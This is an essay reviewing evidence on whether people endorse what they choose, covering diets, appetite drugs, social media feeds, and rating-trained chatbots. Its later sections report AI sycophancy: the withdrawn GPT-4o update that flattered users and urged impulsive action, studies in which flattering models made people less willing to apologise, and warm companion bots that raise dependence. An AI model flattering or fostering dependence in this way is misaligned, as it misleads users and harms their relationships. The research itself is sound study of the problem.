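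Even on the ultra-processed diet, appetite wasn't blind to calories. A meal of 830 kcal at 1.96 kcal per gram weighs about 424 grams, compared with 666 grams for the average unprocessed meal. Had people simply eaten the same weight of food on both diets, the ultra-processed meal would have come to about 1,300 kcal. To keep calories level they needed to eat about 298 grams less, and they ate about 242 grams less. So they made roughly four-fifths of the necessary adjustment, and the remaining fifth was enough to fatten them. (Some of that adjustment may be due to the drinks.)

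The evidence doesn't justify the word "intelligence", though. Someone who likes variety and stops when her stomach is full would also eat plenty of salad and leave some of the steak. To distinguish this from vitamin-seeking, researchers could add the vitamins to the steak and see whether people ate less salad. Brunstrom looked for patterns in data that Hall's team had collected from the same twenty people for another purpose, so the analysis can suggest the idea but not confirm it.

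If the idea is right, it supports the claim of mismatch more than it undermines it. A mismatch requires a trait that worked well under earlier conditions, and people who eat sensibly from whole foods and less sensibly from dense ones fit that description. But the lesson for designers changes. Brunstrom says in HealthDay's *People on Unprocessed Diet Eat More Food But Fewer Calories* (2026) that "overeating is not necessarily the core problem", because ultra-processed food nudges people towards higher-calorie options. On that view, a canteen manager could trust what people choose if she took care over what she offered.

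### Drugs that reduce appetite

None of these trials measured whether people endorsed their appetites. The best evidence on that comes from people who pay for drugs to reduce their appetite. Semaglutide and similar drugs imitate GLP-1, a hormone that the gut releases after a meal. In 2017 John Blundell and colleagues reported a trial in which 30 adults with obesity took semaglutide for twelve weeks and a placebo for another twelve. On the drug they ate about a quarter less when they could eat freely, and they reported fewer cravings and better control over their eating. Many users describe the end of "food noise", meaning constant, unwelcome thoughts about food.

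A woman who buys ice cream most evenings might start paying for semaglutide so that she wants ice cream less. Both purchases count as revealed preferences. She resembles Frankfurt's unwilling addict, who wants the drug but doesn't want to act on that desire. Anyone who thinks people simply want what they buy has to explain why she would pay to change what she wants.

However, she may object only to the consequences of her desire. Suppose a different pill let her eat all the ice cream she liked without gaining weight or harming her health. If she would rather have that pill, she doesn't mind the desire itself. Prescriptions don't show whether people mind the desire or only its consequences, because both groups would ask for semaglutide. Complaints about food noise are better evidence, since someone who is relieved when the thoughts about food stop seems to have minded the thoughts themselves.

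It is also hard to interpret why people stop taking the drug. Some stop because of nausea or the price, which doesn't show that they wanted their appetite back, while others may miss looking forward to dinner. Most people who take these drugs have obesity or diabetes and asked for treatment, so their relief is weak evidence of how the drug would feel to someone of stable weight who enjoys a candy bar after lunch and doesn't want to give it up.

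A user also doesn't need a theory of evolution to decide that she would be better off with less appetite, and a designer doesn't need one to learn from her decision. If her grocery app puts ice cream at the top of the page because she bought it every week last year, the ranking is based on a desire that she now pays to reduce. The app can't infer this from her old orders, but she could tell it.

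## Do people endorse what media feeds give them?

If a woman orders ice cream but also pays for semaglutide, the payment suggests that she wants to eat less of it, which her orders alone wouldn't show. Researchers have looked for similar evidence about phones and feeds. Some offered people a way to limit their own use or money to give up an app, and others asked people what they thought of the posts a feed had picked for them.

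### Limits people set for themselves

In *Digital Addiction* (2021), Allcott, Gentzkow and Song tracked how about 2,000 American adults used Facebook, Instagram, Twitter, Snapchat, YouTube and web browsers on their Android phones. The tracking app also let a randomly chosen group set a daily time limit for each app on their phone. When an app reached its limit, the phone shut it, and in most cases the user couldn't immediately override this. Setting limits was optional, and participants weren't paid for doing it.

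Of the people with this option, 78 per cent set limits tight enough to stop them at times, and kept using them into the final weeks. Over twelve weeks, the group spent 22 fewer minutes a day on the tracked apps than the control group, a cut of 16 per cent. On average, participants would give up $4.20 for three weeks of access to the limits. The wish for constraint was common here, although Sugden regards it as exceptional. But the participants had chosen to join a study of phone use, and the surveys encouraged them to set limits that matched their own ideal screen time. Allcott and colleagues expect that the limits would have had smaller effects without this guidance.

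In a separate part of the experiment, people earned $2.50 for each hour by which they cut their use over three weeks. They cut it by 56 minutes a day, or 39 per cent. They still used the apps 19 minutes a day less in the three weeks after the payments stopped, and 12 minutes a day less in the three weeks after that, which suggests that the apps are habit-forming. The participants had learned of the payments three weeks ahead. Under the theory of rational addiction, they would have started cutting back at once, as smokers did when they knew a tax increase was coming. They accurately predicted the payments' lasting effect, but their early cutback was only 12 per cent of what the economists' model predicts for people who act on such knowledge.

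Hanson asked for proof that people underestimate their problems with self-control. The control group did so only slightly. They used the apps about 6 minutes a day more than they had predicted, an error of 4 per cent. So most of these people roughly knew how much they would use their phones, but they still used them more than they wanted to, and they could easily override the limits that phones already offered.

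Allcott and colleagues estimate that self-control problems account for 48 minutes a day, or 31 per cent of use. This is more than twice the 22 minutes they measured, because their model includes the effect of habit, in which using less today reduces the desire to use tomorrow. The estimate depends on assumptions about how habits fade, and it may be too low because they assumed that the limits removed self-control problems completely. Even if the estimate is right, more than two thirds of use would remain without these problems. The effect also varies widely between people. According to the policy brief *Digital addiction* (Allcott, Gentzkow and Song, 2026), self-control problems add less than 10 minutes a day for 22 per cent of participants and more than an hour for 32 per cent.

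People who received either the limits or the payments said they lost less sleep to their phones and less often used them for longer than they intended. Those who received payments also reported better concentration, but no clear change in happiness, life satisfaction, anxiety or depression. So there is good evidence that many people regret how long they spend on their phones, but this doesn't show that they dislike what they see there. Someone who wants half an hour of Instagram instead of an hour may be happy with the posts.

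### Students who would pay to lose TikTok

A person with perfect self-control might still wish a platform didn't exist. If students arrange all their parties on Instagram, a student who leaves will miss the parties. She has good reason to stay, although she might be happier if nobody used it. In *When Product Markets Become Collective Traps*, Bursztyn, Handel and colleagues (2025) look for cases like this, where active users of a product would prefer that it didn't exist.

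They asked more than 1,000 American college students how much money they would need to give up TikTok or Instagram for four weeks. Students knew that they might receive a real offer at a randomly chosen price, which gave them a reason to answer truthfully. The researchers then changed what the other participants at the same university would do. Their policy brief, *Product market traps in social media* (Bursztyn, Handel and colleagues, 2026), reports these averages:

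| Who gives up the platform for four weeks | TikTok | Instagram |
|---|---|---|
| Only the student | Wants $55 | Wants $47 |
| The student and some of the others | Wants $39 | Wants $37 |
| All participants, as valued by users | Would pay $24 | Would pay $6 |
| All participants, as valued by users and non-users | Would pay $43 | Would pay $9 |

The first row implies that a thousand TikTok users would together get $55,000 worth of value from four weeks on the app, while the third implies that they would together pay $24,000 for everyone to lose it. The first sum assumes that everybody else keeps using TikTok, so it counts not being left out as a benefit of the app. TikTok also has no data on people who don't use it, and 83 per cent of the non-users in the experiment would have paid for the others to stop.

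The students' answers to a simpler question don't closely match the values they put on the apps. Only 33 per cent of TikTok users said they would prefer a world without it, although 60 per cent put a negative value on its use on campus. For Instagram, 57 per cent preferred a world without it, but only 46 per cent gave it a negative value. Some students may want a month's break from TikTok without wanting it gone for good, but that can't explain the Instagram figures. The students weren't objecting to technology in general, since only 5 per cent wanted a world without the Maps app.

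When Bursztyn and colleagues asked users who wanted a shared break why they kept using the platform, the most common main reason was fear of missing out, given by 76 per cent for Instagram and 40 per cent for TikTok. A student who stays for this reason may not regret a single evening on Instagram. While everyone else is there, she might choose to use it even after careful thought, and a lock on her phone would leave her worse off. A better ranking of posts might not help her much either.

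Bursztyn and colleagues acknowledge that college students are heavy users and differ from older people. The averages also obscure the students who would lose from a ban, since about 40 per cent of TikTok users do not place a negative value on its presence.

### What Twitter users said about their tweets

Milli, Carroll and colleagues (2023), in *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media*, tested whether people want the particular posts they get. The study involved 806 Twitter users in February 2023. A browser extension collected the first ten tweets that Twitter's ranking algorithm would have shown each user, and the researchers collected the ten most recent tweets from accounts the user followed. Users saw both sets mixed together and said, for each tweet, whether they wanted to see others like it.

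Twitter's own tests had found that people spend more time on the site with the ranked feed. But users rated the ranked tweets only 0.06 standard deviations higher than the recent ones. If ratings followed a bell curve, users would rate a ranked tweet higher than a recent one about 52 times in 100. They rated ranked political tweets 0.18 standard deviations lower than recent ones, so they would rate the recent one higher about 55 times in 100. The ranked political tweets also expressed much more anger and left readers with a lower opinion of their political opponents.

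Milli and colleagues conclude that Twitter's algorithm doesn't cater to users' stated preferences. That is fair for political tweets but too strong for the feed as a whole, which users liked slightly better than the unranked one. Ranked tweets made readers a little happier, but also angrier, sadder and more anxious. Still, the audit makes it hard to treat extra time on the site as a sign of much extra value.

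The researchers then simulated a feed built on stated preferences by keeping the ten tweets each user had rated highest out of about twenty. This feed was less angry and made users happier. It was also less partisan, but almost entirely because it had fewer tweets from the other side. Hostility towards the user's own side fell, while hostility towards the other side stayed about the same.

The Facebook audit that Kleinberg et al. discuss found the opposite pattern for ethnic and religious groups, where users' survey answers favoured their own group less than the feed did. Milli and colleagues suggest that political loyalty may be partly a considered preference and not just a quick reaction. Alternatively, people may be less ashamed to admit political bias in a survey than ethnic or religious bias.

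This drawback may be avoidable. Because users could answer only yes, no or indifferent, many tweets tied. When the researchers broke ties in favour of tweets without hostility instead of at random, hostile content fell sharply and users saw no more of their own side than before. This fix adds the designer's judgement to the user's, but only where the user has expressed no preference. It is unclear how either version would work with millions of tweets to choose from, including more civil ones from opponents.

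### The article people would ideally read

People can want things they would rather not want, so the question "Do you want to see this?" is ambiguous. Khambatta, Mariadassou and colleagues (2023), in *Tailoring recommendation algorithms to ideal preferences makes users better off*, separated the two meanings by asking 898 people how much they "actually" wanted to read various news articles and how much they would "ideally" want to. They then used the answers to train models to predict both kinds of preference from a person's reactions to other articles.

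In the main experiment, 6,488 new participants reacted to 42 articles and were then each recommended one of ten others. The researchers chose the recommendation by predicted actual preferences, by predicted ideal preferences, or at random. The models for ideal preferences were more likely to recommend personal finance tips, while those for actual preferences were more likely to recommend a story about a celebrity-style paternity scandal. The table covers the 2,504 people for whom the two models would have recommended different articles. All answers except the first are on a seven-point scale.

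| | Actual preference | Ideal preference |
|---|---|---|
| Chose to read the article | 52% | 40% |
| Enjoyed reading it | 4.02 | 3.52 |
| Felt better off for reading it | 3.20 | 3.91 |
| Felt the time was well spent | 3.87 | 4.26 |
| Would use the service again | 3.30 | 3.48 |

People who received the ideal recommendation would also pay 19 per cent more a month for the service. But they enjoyed the article less, and someone who has just finished a long shift may care more about enjoyment than about improving her finances.

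Everyone had to read the recommended article, even those who had declined it, but people using a real feed can skip it. If 52 people in 100 open the tempting article and 40 open the worthy one, the worthy one has to do each reader more than 1.3 times as much good to do more good overall. We can't tell from the ratings whether it does, because their scale has no true zero, so a score of 3.91 doesn't mean 1.22 times as much good as a score of 3.20.

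People may also overrate the benefit of articles they think they should read. Nobody checked whether readers of the finance tips later saved any money. The experiment shows that people can tell a temptation from something they approve of, and that software can learn the difference, but a single article can't show whether they would be happy with a whole feed of such articles.

### Changing a live feed

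Engineers at a short-video platform added users' questionnaire answers to the signals that ranked its videos. *Towards End-to-End Alignment of User Satisfaction via Questionnaire in Video Recommendation* (2026) describes a seven-day test on 5.1 per cent of the platform's main traffic. Users reported more satisfaction, watched for longer, and left more likes and comments. But the platform kept its existing ranking signals, so the test can't show what would happen if it ranked by stated preferences alone.

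Seven days is also too short to support the paper's claim of "sustained user value". *Evaluating for the long term* (2026), which collects lessons from technology companies, reports that the effect of a ranking change on the number of daily users can take about a month to reach half its final size. If the remaining gap keeps halving every month, about 15 per cent of the effect will be visible after a week and about 88 per cent after three months.

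Sometimes the effect changes direction. YouTube lowered the ranking of videos it classified as "trashy" or tabloid-style, and after three weeks watch time had fallen by 0.5 per cent. After three months it had recovered and was higher than in a comparison group. A manager who ended the test at three weeks would have concluded that users wanted those videos back. Still, people may watch more without being any happier about it, and YouTube decided which videos were trashy.

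In *The political effects of X's feed algorithm*, Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues (2026) tested whether an engaging feed makes people more satisfied with their lives. In the summer of 2023, they randomly assigned users of X, formerly Twitter, to the ranked or chronological feed for about seven weeks, and 4,965 people finished the study. Switching from the chronological feed to the ranked one raised engagement by 0.14 standard deviations but had no significant effect on well-being. Switching from the ranked feed to the chronological one had no significant effect on well-being either.

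Switching to the ranked feed also moved people's views on policy and current events 0.12 standard deviations in a conservative direction, and switching away from it didn't move them back. Gauthier and colleagues think this is partly because the ranked feed leads people to follow conservative activists, whom they keep following after they leave it. This complicates Milli and colleagues' comparison, as they recognise. An earlier version of the feed may have suggested the accounts someone follows, so those accounts may not reflect her own deliberate choices.

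The largest of these field experiments, *The Prosocial Ranking Challenge* (Stray, Baker and colleagues, 2026), tested five algorithms meant to reduce political hostility on Facebook, Reddit and X. It ran for six months around the 2024 American election with 9,386 participants, and the researchers changed feeds without asking users what they wanted to see. One algorithm promoted posts that showed qualities such as compassion and curiosity and demoted insults and outrage, while another inserted news from reliable sources.

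Across the five algorithms, the gap between how warmly people felt towards their own party and towards the other narrowed by about 1.5 points on a 100-point scale. Daily use fell by about 22 seconds on Facebook and 12 on Reddit, but rose by 19 on X. People also reported slightly worse experiences on the platforms, by 0.038 standard deviations, mainly because of the algorithm that added news and one that showed posts challenging political stereotypes.

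A feed that is better for society may therefore be a little worse for its users by their own account. The evidence that it is worse for users is firmer than the evidence that it is better for society. Stray and colleagues tested ten outcomes, and the drop in polarisation was only just statistically significant, although a ten-day experiment on X by Piccardi and colleagues had found a similar drop of 2.1 points. Both effects might be larger in practice, because the researchers could change feeds only on desktop computers, and people do most of their scrolling on phones.

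### Features borrowed from slot machines

How posts arrive may matter as much as which posts arrive. Natasha Dow Schüll, an anthropologist at New York University, spent 15 years studying video slot machines and the people who play them, some of them for 24 or even 48 hours without a break. KIOS's *The surprising origin of 4 features that superglue kids* (2026) describes four features of these machines that she later noticed in phone apps:

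- *Solitude.* The player is alone with the machine, so nobody else's behaviour prompts her to stop.
- *Bottomlessness.* There is always another game or video, and no natural end.
- *Speed.* The next one starts almost at once.
- *Teasing.* The player gets something close to what she wants, which suggests that the real thing is coming soon.

According to Schüll, the combination puts people into a trance she calls the "machine zone", in which they lose track of time and place. In the model of a user with an impulsive and a reflective part, all four features would make the user more likely to continue without stopping to think.

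The evidence for the individual features is uneven. Schüll found in the gambling industry's own research that people who play faster gamble for longer, but applying this to feeds relies on analogy. Studies have found that children who regularly use screens alone in their bedrooms are more likely to develop problematic use. That may be because solitude removes the cues to stop, or because unhappy children spend more time alone in their rooms. The idea that bottomless feeds matter rests mostly on common sense, though a platform could easily test it by ending some users' feeds after fifty posts and later asking them whether they were glad.

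Jonathan Morrow, a neuroscientist and psychiatrist at the University of Michigan, thinks teasing may matter most. He says apps identify what people want, then withhold it and offer something close instead. But a feed that predicted people's preferences poorly would also show them near misses. An auditor could tell the difference by checking whether the software holds back the posts it predicts a user will like best.

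Teasing is also the most plausibly linked to an evolved tendency. Psychologists have known since B. F. Skinner's work in the mid-twentieth century that rats will keep pressing a lever, and pigeons pecking a key, for a long time if the reward comes unpredictably. A tendency shared by such different animals is probably old, and it would have helped an animal searching for scattered food to persist after a few failures. Experiments have demonstrated the persistence, but the explanation about scattered food is a plausible hypothesis, and neither shows that unpredictability keeps people scrolling.

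For the other three features, mismatch is only a hypothesis. Perhaps people never needed a strong internal signal to stop looking at new things, because in the ancestral environment the new things soon ran out. But nobody has shown that the loss of this limit causes overuse, which Lea and colleagues' criteria for a mismatch require.

The evidence is better for the content of feeds. Lerman argues that platforms exploit people's evolved sensitivity to status, belonging and rivalry between groups. The Twitter audit supports part of this, since the algorithm showed users more anger and hostility than they said they wanted. The audit didn't test whether the sensitivity evolved. Users' own ratings favoured their political side too, so they don't reject all of these tendencies when asked.

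### Addictive or just engaging?

Allcott and colleagues define addiction as habit formation combined with self-control problems. They found both in social media use, so they group it with cigarettes and alcohol. Meta and Google dispute that their products are addictive.

The companies can reasonably object to the word "addictive". On this definition, crisps and television serials might be addictive too. The experiment didn't include diagnoses, and doctors usually look for something more serious, such as use that continues despite damage to a person's health or work. Many participants also cut back substantially for $2.50 an hour. This suggests that the pull is fairly weak for many people, though it isn't decisive, because payments also help some drug users abstain.

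However, a product can be addictive even if most of its users aren't addicted. Alcohol is widely considered addictive, although most drinkers don't become alcoholics. The third of participants who lost more than an hour a day to self-control problems have a real complaint, whatever the average user's experience.

For a designer or regulator, it is more useful to ask which features cause the trouble. In their policy brief, Allcott and colleagues call it a key challenge to distinguish addictive features from merely engaging ones. One way would be to ask users how long they plan to stay, as with the hobby and gossip feeds. If a new feature increases the time they spend but not the time they plan to spend, it has probably made the app harder to leave.

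### Verdicts and findings

Courts have begun to decide whether companies are liable for such features. In March 2026 a Los Angeles jury found against Meta and YouTube. At the trial, the plaintiff's lawyer accused the companies of building "digital casinos". In April KIOS described the case as one of two landmark cases that found social media companies liable for endangering and harming children. Meta and Google, which owns YouTube, were appealing.

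A much larger trial began in California in August 2026. The attorneys general of 29 American states allege that Meta intentionally designed addictive systems, knowing they put users at risk. *Will Meta be found guilty of driving social media addiction?* (Hutchinson, 2026) cites projections that Meta could face claims of more than $1 trillion if it loses, compared with a market value of around $1.5 trillion.

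These cases depend partly on what the companies knew and on harm to children. The experiments by Allcott and by Bursztyn and their colleagues included only adults, so they are indirect evidence about children at best. A verdict for one plaintiff also doesn't show how many other users regret their time on the same app.

The European Commission has instead applied the Digital Services Act, the European Union's law on online platforms. In February 2026 it issued a preliminary finding that TikTok's addictive design, including infinite scroll and autoplay, broke the Act. In July it said that the addictive designs of Facebook and Instagram did too (Moon, 2026, *EU says Facebook and Instagram's 'addictive' design is illegal*). The word "illegal" in that headline doesn't by itself mean that the case is over. Under the Act, a company can contest a preliminary finding or offer to change its product,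 and the Commission can impose a fine for the breach only if it adopts a formal decision of non-compliance.

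## Are ratings and stated wishes safer targets than behaviour?

Feeds learn mostly from what people do, but chatbots can also learn from what people say. Users put their wishes into words, and some rate the answers. According to the argument against satisfying desires, these stated preferences will often mislead designers too, even though they seem to avoid the problems with clicks. Chatbots provide a way to test that premise, because developers have trained them on people's judgements for several years.

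### How a rating changes a chatbot

Suppose a man quarrels with his brother after bringing up an unpaid loan in front of the whole family at their mother's birthday dinner. He asks a chatbot whether he was right. A frank reply would be that he had a fair complaint but owes his brother an apology for the way he made it. A flattering reply would be that he was right to stand up for himself.

Developers turn people's opinions of such replies into training in roughly four steps:

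1. The chatbot writes several replies to the same message.
2. People choose the reply they prefer, or users press a thumbs-up or thumbs-down button.
3. Engineers train a second model, known as a reward model, to predict these judgements, so that it can score replies nobody has rated.
4. The chatbot writes many more replies, and the training software adjusts it to make high-scoring replies more likely and low-scoring ones less likely.

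A common version of step 3 assumes that if two replies have scores *a* and *b*, a rater will prefer the first with probability

1/(1 + e^(*b* − *a*)).

If 60 per cent of raters prefer the flattering reply, it will score about 0.4 higher than the frank one. Step 4 rewards the chatbot for producing whichever reply scores higher, so unless something else restrains it, training will push it towards flattering nearly everyone, including people like the 40 per cent who preferred the frank reply.

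The timing of the rating matters too. A programmer who asks for code can run it before she rates it, but the man rates his advice before he decides whether to phone his brother. He knows how the reply made him feel, but not how well it will work. He has not yet been harmed by any sycophancy in it, meaning an AI system's tendency to agree with or flatter its user even when this makes its answers less accurate or goes against the user's interests.

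### The update that OpenAI withdrew

On Thursday 24 April 2025 OpenAI began releasing an update to GPT-4o, the model then behind ChatGPT, and withdrew it within days. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes how the updated model flattered users, but also went along with their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. The company recognised the problem by Sunday, changed the model's built-in instructions that night and began restoring the earlier version on Monday.

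OpenAI trains its models on several reward signals at once, such as whether an answer is correct, helpful and safe, and whether users like it. The April update added a signal based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down data. The company says this data is often useful because a thumbs-down usually means that something went wrong. But its early assessment was that the new signal and several other changes, including to how the model used its memory of past chats, had together weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

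Invented figures show how a small change in the mix could do this. Suppose the main signal scores the frank reply to the man at 0.8 and the flattering one at 0.6, while users' thumbs ratings score them at 0.5 and 0.9. If thumbs ratings make up 30 per cent of the total, the frank reply scores higher, by 0.71 to 0.69. If they make up 40 per cent, the flattering reply scores higher, by 0.72 to 0.68, and training starts to push the chatbot towards flattery.

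OpenAI's checks before release didn't stop the update. Results from its standard tests looked good, but none of the tests it required before a release measured sycophancy. Some expert testers said the new model "felt" slightly off, but OpenAI released it because a small group of users who tried it seemed to like it, a decision the company later called wrong. In an earlier statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, the company admitted that it had focused too much on short-term feedback and promised to give heavy weight to long-term satisfaction.

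This is a company's explanation of its own mistake, published a week after the event. It doesn't separate the effect of the thumbs data from the effects of the other changes, so the thumbs data may have contributed less than the account suggests. The failure of the user test is more instructive, because OpenAI used people's immediate approval both to help train the model and to check the result, so the check was likely to share any fault in the training. User feedback also helped the company see the problem once the model was in general use, so what users say isn't always misleading.

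### Flattering advice about real quarrels

OpenAI's account doesn't cover how flattery affected users. Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026) tested this with advice about personal conflicts in *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, published in *Science*. They first found that 11 leading models endorsed users' actions 49 per cent more often than human advisers did. The models also took the writer's side in 51 per cent of 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum whose members had judged the writer to be in the wrong.

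They then ran three experiments with 2,405 people in the United States. In two of them, participants imagined themselves in a quarrel in which the forum had judged them to be in the wrong, and read a reply that either endorsed or criticised what they had done. In the third, 800 people recalled a real conflict and discussed it with a chatbot over eight turns. Half talked to a version that endorsed users' actions about as often as leading commercial systems do, and the rest to a version that disapproved.

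After the live chat, people who had talked to the sycophantic version rated themselves about one point more "in the right" on a seven-point scale, 25 per cent higher than the other group. They were also 10 per cent less willing to apologise or otherwise repair the relationship. The effects were larger in the imagined quarrels, where this willingness fell by 28 per cent in one experiment and 21 per cent in the other. Participants also wrote to the other person in the quarrel, and 75 per cent of those who had received critical advice apologised or admitted fault, compared with 50 per cent of those who had received flattering advice.

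Yet people rated the flattering replies 9 to 15 per cent higher in quality. They also trusted the flattering model more and were 13 per cent more willing to return to it with similar questions. Many described it as "objective", "fair" or "honest". In Cheng and colleagues' study, participants who were told that a human had written the reply rated it more highly than those who thought an AI had, but flattery swayed both groups' judgement of the quarrel about equally.

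A developer who trained on these ratings would reward the advice that made people less likely to apologise. It is harder to say whether that advice was worse for them. Nobody outside the live chats knew who had been at fault, so some participants who became more sure of themselves may have been right. The researchers measured intentions a few minutes after the conversation and didn't find out who later apologised.

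The experiments also had no neutral condition. Disapproval may have caused some of the difference between the groups by making people doubt themselves, and some of the difference in ratings may have come from people's dislike of being criticised. Cheng and colleagues had tried neutral replies, but found that people often took them as agreement.

A later project that shares two authors with Cheng's did include a neutral chatbot, which offered several perspectives without taking sides. In one experiment with 1,099 people, *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues, 2026) found that a single conversation with a sycophantic chatbot didn't make people blame the other person more or consider that person's perspective less. The experiment isn't a direct replication, because blame and perspective-taking are different outcomes from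 willingness to apologise. But it is a reason to suspect that flattery does less harm relative to a balanced reply than relative to criticism.

### Recognising flattery and choosing it anyway

People may rate flattery highly because they don't notice it, in which case a better question might solve the problem. Results in *The Social Sycophancy Scale* (2026) suggest that people notice it easily when asked directly. They rated chatbots designed to be highly sycophantic 2.3 standard deviations higher on sycophancy than chatbots designed to be less so. If the ratings follow a bell curve, a random rating of a highly sycophantic chatbot would exceed a random rating of a less sycophantic one about 95% of the time. So a developer could ask users whether the chatbot agreed with them too readily, which a thumbs-up would not reveal.

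But people may recognise flattery and still want it. Ibrahim and colleagues had 500 people talk briefly with three unlabelled chatbots, one sycophantic, one neutral and one challenging, and then choose the one they would most like to keep talking to. The sycophantic one received 54.6 per cent of the choices, compared with a third in an even split. People who chose it tended to say it had understood them best and was the easiest to talk to. Those who chose the challenging one more often said it gave the most objective advice.

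Earlier in the same project, before talking to any chatbot, people had said that emotional support and recognition of their strengths mattered much less from an AI system than from someone close to them, while practical advice mattered about equally from both. In a further experiment, users rated the sycophantic chatbot as providing more emotional support and recognition than the neutral one, but no more practical help. People's later choice therefore didn't match their stated wishes. They may have discovered that they liked comfort from a machine more than they expected, or the comfort may have drawn them away from what they came for. We can't tell which from the choice alone.

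It can be sensible to want comfort, for instance after a terrible day, when someone plans to think about the quarrel tomorrow. *User Detection and Response Patterns of Sycophantic Behavior in Conversational AI* (2026) collects accounts from ChatGPT users, some of whom credit its validation with real improvements in their mental health. Others complain that its feedback became meaningless once they saw that it would endorse any position, and some lost motivation when they realised that their confidence had come from flattery. These accounts show that validation can have both kinds of effect, but not how common each is.

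Naveed and Fain (2026), in *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap*, compared what people value in general with what they reward in practice. They cite an international survey in which truthfulness was the trait people most often said they wanted from AI. They then used instructions to create three versions of one model: an "objective" version told to put accuracy before agreement, a mildly sycophantic version and a strongly sycophantic one. A fourth version had no such instructions. When a simulated user kept pressing for a wrong answer, the objective version was accurate 81.9 per cent of the time, the uninstructed version 59.6 per cent, and the strongly sycophantic version 8.7 per cent.

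About 200 people then used one of the four versions to discuss policies such as a four-day working week, and about 200 others used one to get feedback on emails they had written. People found the objective version less respectful and less satisfying than any of the others. They didn't rate the sycophantic versions significantly higher than the uninstructed one.

These findings don't establish that people claim to want the truth and then punish it, because different people answered the survey and rated the chatbots. The objective version also had instructions to hold its position unless a user offered new evidence or a valid reason, which may seem stubborn on a subject where reasonable people disagree, such as a four-day week. It was more accurate on a separate test of factual questions, so the people who rated it may have had little chance to benefit from that accuracy.

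The results for the sycophantic versions are more worrying for anyone who relies on ratings, because a model that gives up the right answer almost every time someone objects got about the same ratings as one that keeps it most of the time. A developer looking only at these conversations would have had no warning. But extra flattery didn't raise ratings, so a developer who wants high ratings may have little reason to make models more sycophantic than they already are. Naveed and Fain also found no significant differences in how often people changed their opinions or in the quality of their final emails, which suggests that sycophancy does limited damage in some everyday tasks.

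### Companions and the need to belong

Many people also use chatbots for friendship, romance or emotional support. *Artificial Intelligence, Fundamental Motives, and Evolutionary Mismatch* (Lim, Yong and Tan, 2025) explains why this might appeal to evolved desires. Living in groups protected ancestral humans from enemies and hunger, so people evolved to watch for signs that others accept them. Rejection lowers their self-esteem and prompts them to conform, cooperate and try to win others back. New stimuli can "hijack" such a motive, as candy hijacks the taste for sweetness.

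Lim and colleagues treat companions mainly as rivals to a romantic partner, but the idea extends easily to friendship. A chatbot that remembers a man's birthday and sympathises with him about his brother gives him the signs of acceptance, but it can't lend him money, sit with him in hospital or introduce him to anyone, which are some of the things acceptance used to bring.

The same framework also predicts that people will distrust chatbots. Lim and colleagues argue that people may treat a machine that seems human as a stranger from another group and become suspicious of it. Both reactions occur, but a theory that allows for either is hard to test unless it specifies which features of a chatbot produce which reaction. The paper also cites evidence against the fear that this technology will isolate people. In one study, people in relationships who had flirted with a virtual character desired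 their real partners more afterwards.

### Did wanting and liking come apart?

Kirk, Davidson and colleagues (2025), in *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*, tested what happens over a month. They found a pattern in a model's internal activity that corresponds to seeking a relationship through humour, displays of emotion and personal disclosures. They added or subtracted this pattern in measured amounts to make five versions of the model, ranging from cold and formal to very warm. Each of 2,028 British adults was randomly assigned to one version and talked with it for five to ten minutes every weekday for four weeks. Another 1,506 people had a single conversation and answered questions a month later.

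In the first session, people found the relationship-seeking versions 11 points more engaging than the cold ones on a 100-point scale. By the twentieth, the gap had shrunk to 4 points, partly because people had come to like the cold versions more. A developer who compared them after one conversation would have overestimated the lasting advantage nearly threefold. The warmest version was also less popular than a moderately warm one, so a stronger cue didn't always produce a stronger response here. The gulls that hesitated over the biggest dummy eggs showed a similar limit.

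While liking fell, several signs of wanting rose. Each week people reported how sad they felt when their conversations ended. This sadness increased over the month in every group, and slightly faster with the relationship-seeking versions. At the end, people who had used those versions were about 6 points more inclined to seek AI companionship in future. Kirk and colleagues interpret this as an early sign that wanting was separating from liking, the split that Berridge produced in rats.

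The evidence for a split is suggestive but not strong. Most of the rise in sadness came in the final week, when people were about to lose the chatbot, and someone can be sad to lose something without craving it. People still found the relationship-seeking versions more engaging than the cold ones at the end, so they hadn't stopped liking them. People could also spend extra time on a goodbye message, and 44 per cent did, but on average those with a relationship-seeking version were no more likely to do so than those with a cold one.

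Kirk and colleagues also sorted participants by whether their liking for the chatbot and their sadness at parting from it had gone up or down. They found that 23 per cent were growing sadder at parting while liking the chatbot less, but about 25 per cent would fall into this group if the two trends were random and unrelated. The comparison between versions is more informative. For every 23 people who used a relationship-seeking version instead of a cold one, about one more showed the pattern.

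The month of warm conversation had no detectable effect on loneliness, social connection, depression, anxiety or general well-being. The estimate for emotional health was precise enough to rule out an average change of more than about a twentieth of a standard deviation in either direction. This is good evidence against large average harms or benefits from brief daily use by the general public over a month. It is much weaker evidence about people who talk to a companion for hours or who are already in distress. Kirk and colleagues cite other research that found better moods, less loneliness and fewer suicidal thoughts among users.

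Kirk and other co-authors had earlier argued that AI companions need "socioaffective alignment", meaning that a system should serve its user well within a relationship that itself changes what the user wants and feels. They worry that a system could otherwise win approval by making people need it. The rise in demand for future companionship fits that worry, although four weeks is too short to show what that demand leads to.

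Agreement seems to keep its appeal longer than warmth does. In a study of 1,364 people, Ibrahim and colleagues had some discuss personal matters with a sycophantic, neutral or challenging chatbot every other day for three weeks, while the rest had no chatbot. Users of the sycophantic chatbot felt more understood from the start, and the feeling grew. By the end, they were nearly as inclined to take personal problems to it as to friends and family. They were also slightly less satisfied with their real social lives than users of the neutral chatbot (5.51 against 5.70 on a seven-point scale), though they spent no less time with other people.

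### Four ways to ask

The studies suggest that people's answers depend a good deal on how and when a designer asks. She could question the man with the unpaid loan in at least four ways.

| Way of asking | When he answers | What he might say |
|---|---|---|
| Instant rating | On reading the reply | Thumbs up for being told he was right |
| Later rating | A month afterwards | The advice was fine, though his brother still isn't speaking to him |
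| Standing instruction | Before any quarrel | "Tell me when I'm in the wrong" |
| Reflective interview | In an unhurried talk about what he cares about | He would like his money back, but he would rather have his brother at Christmas |

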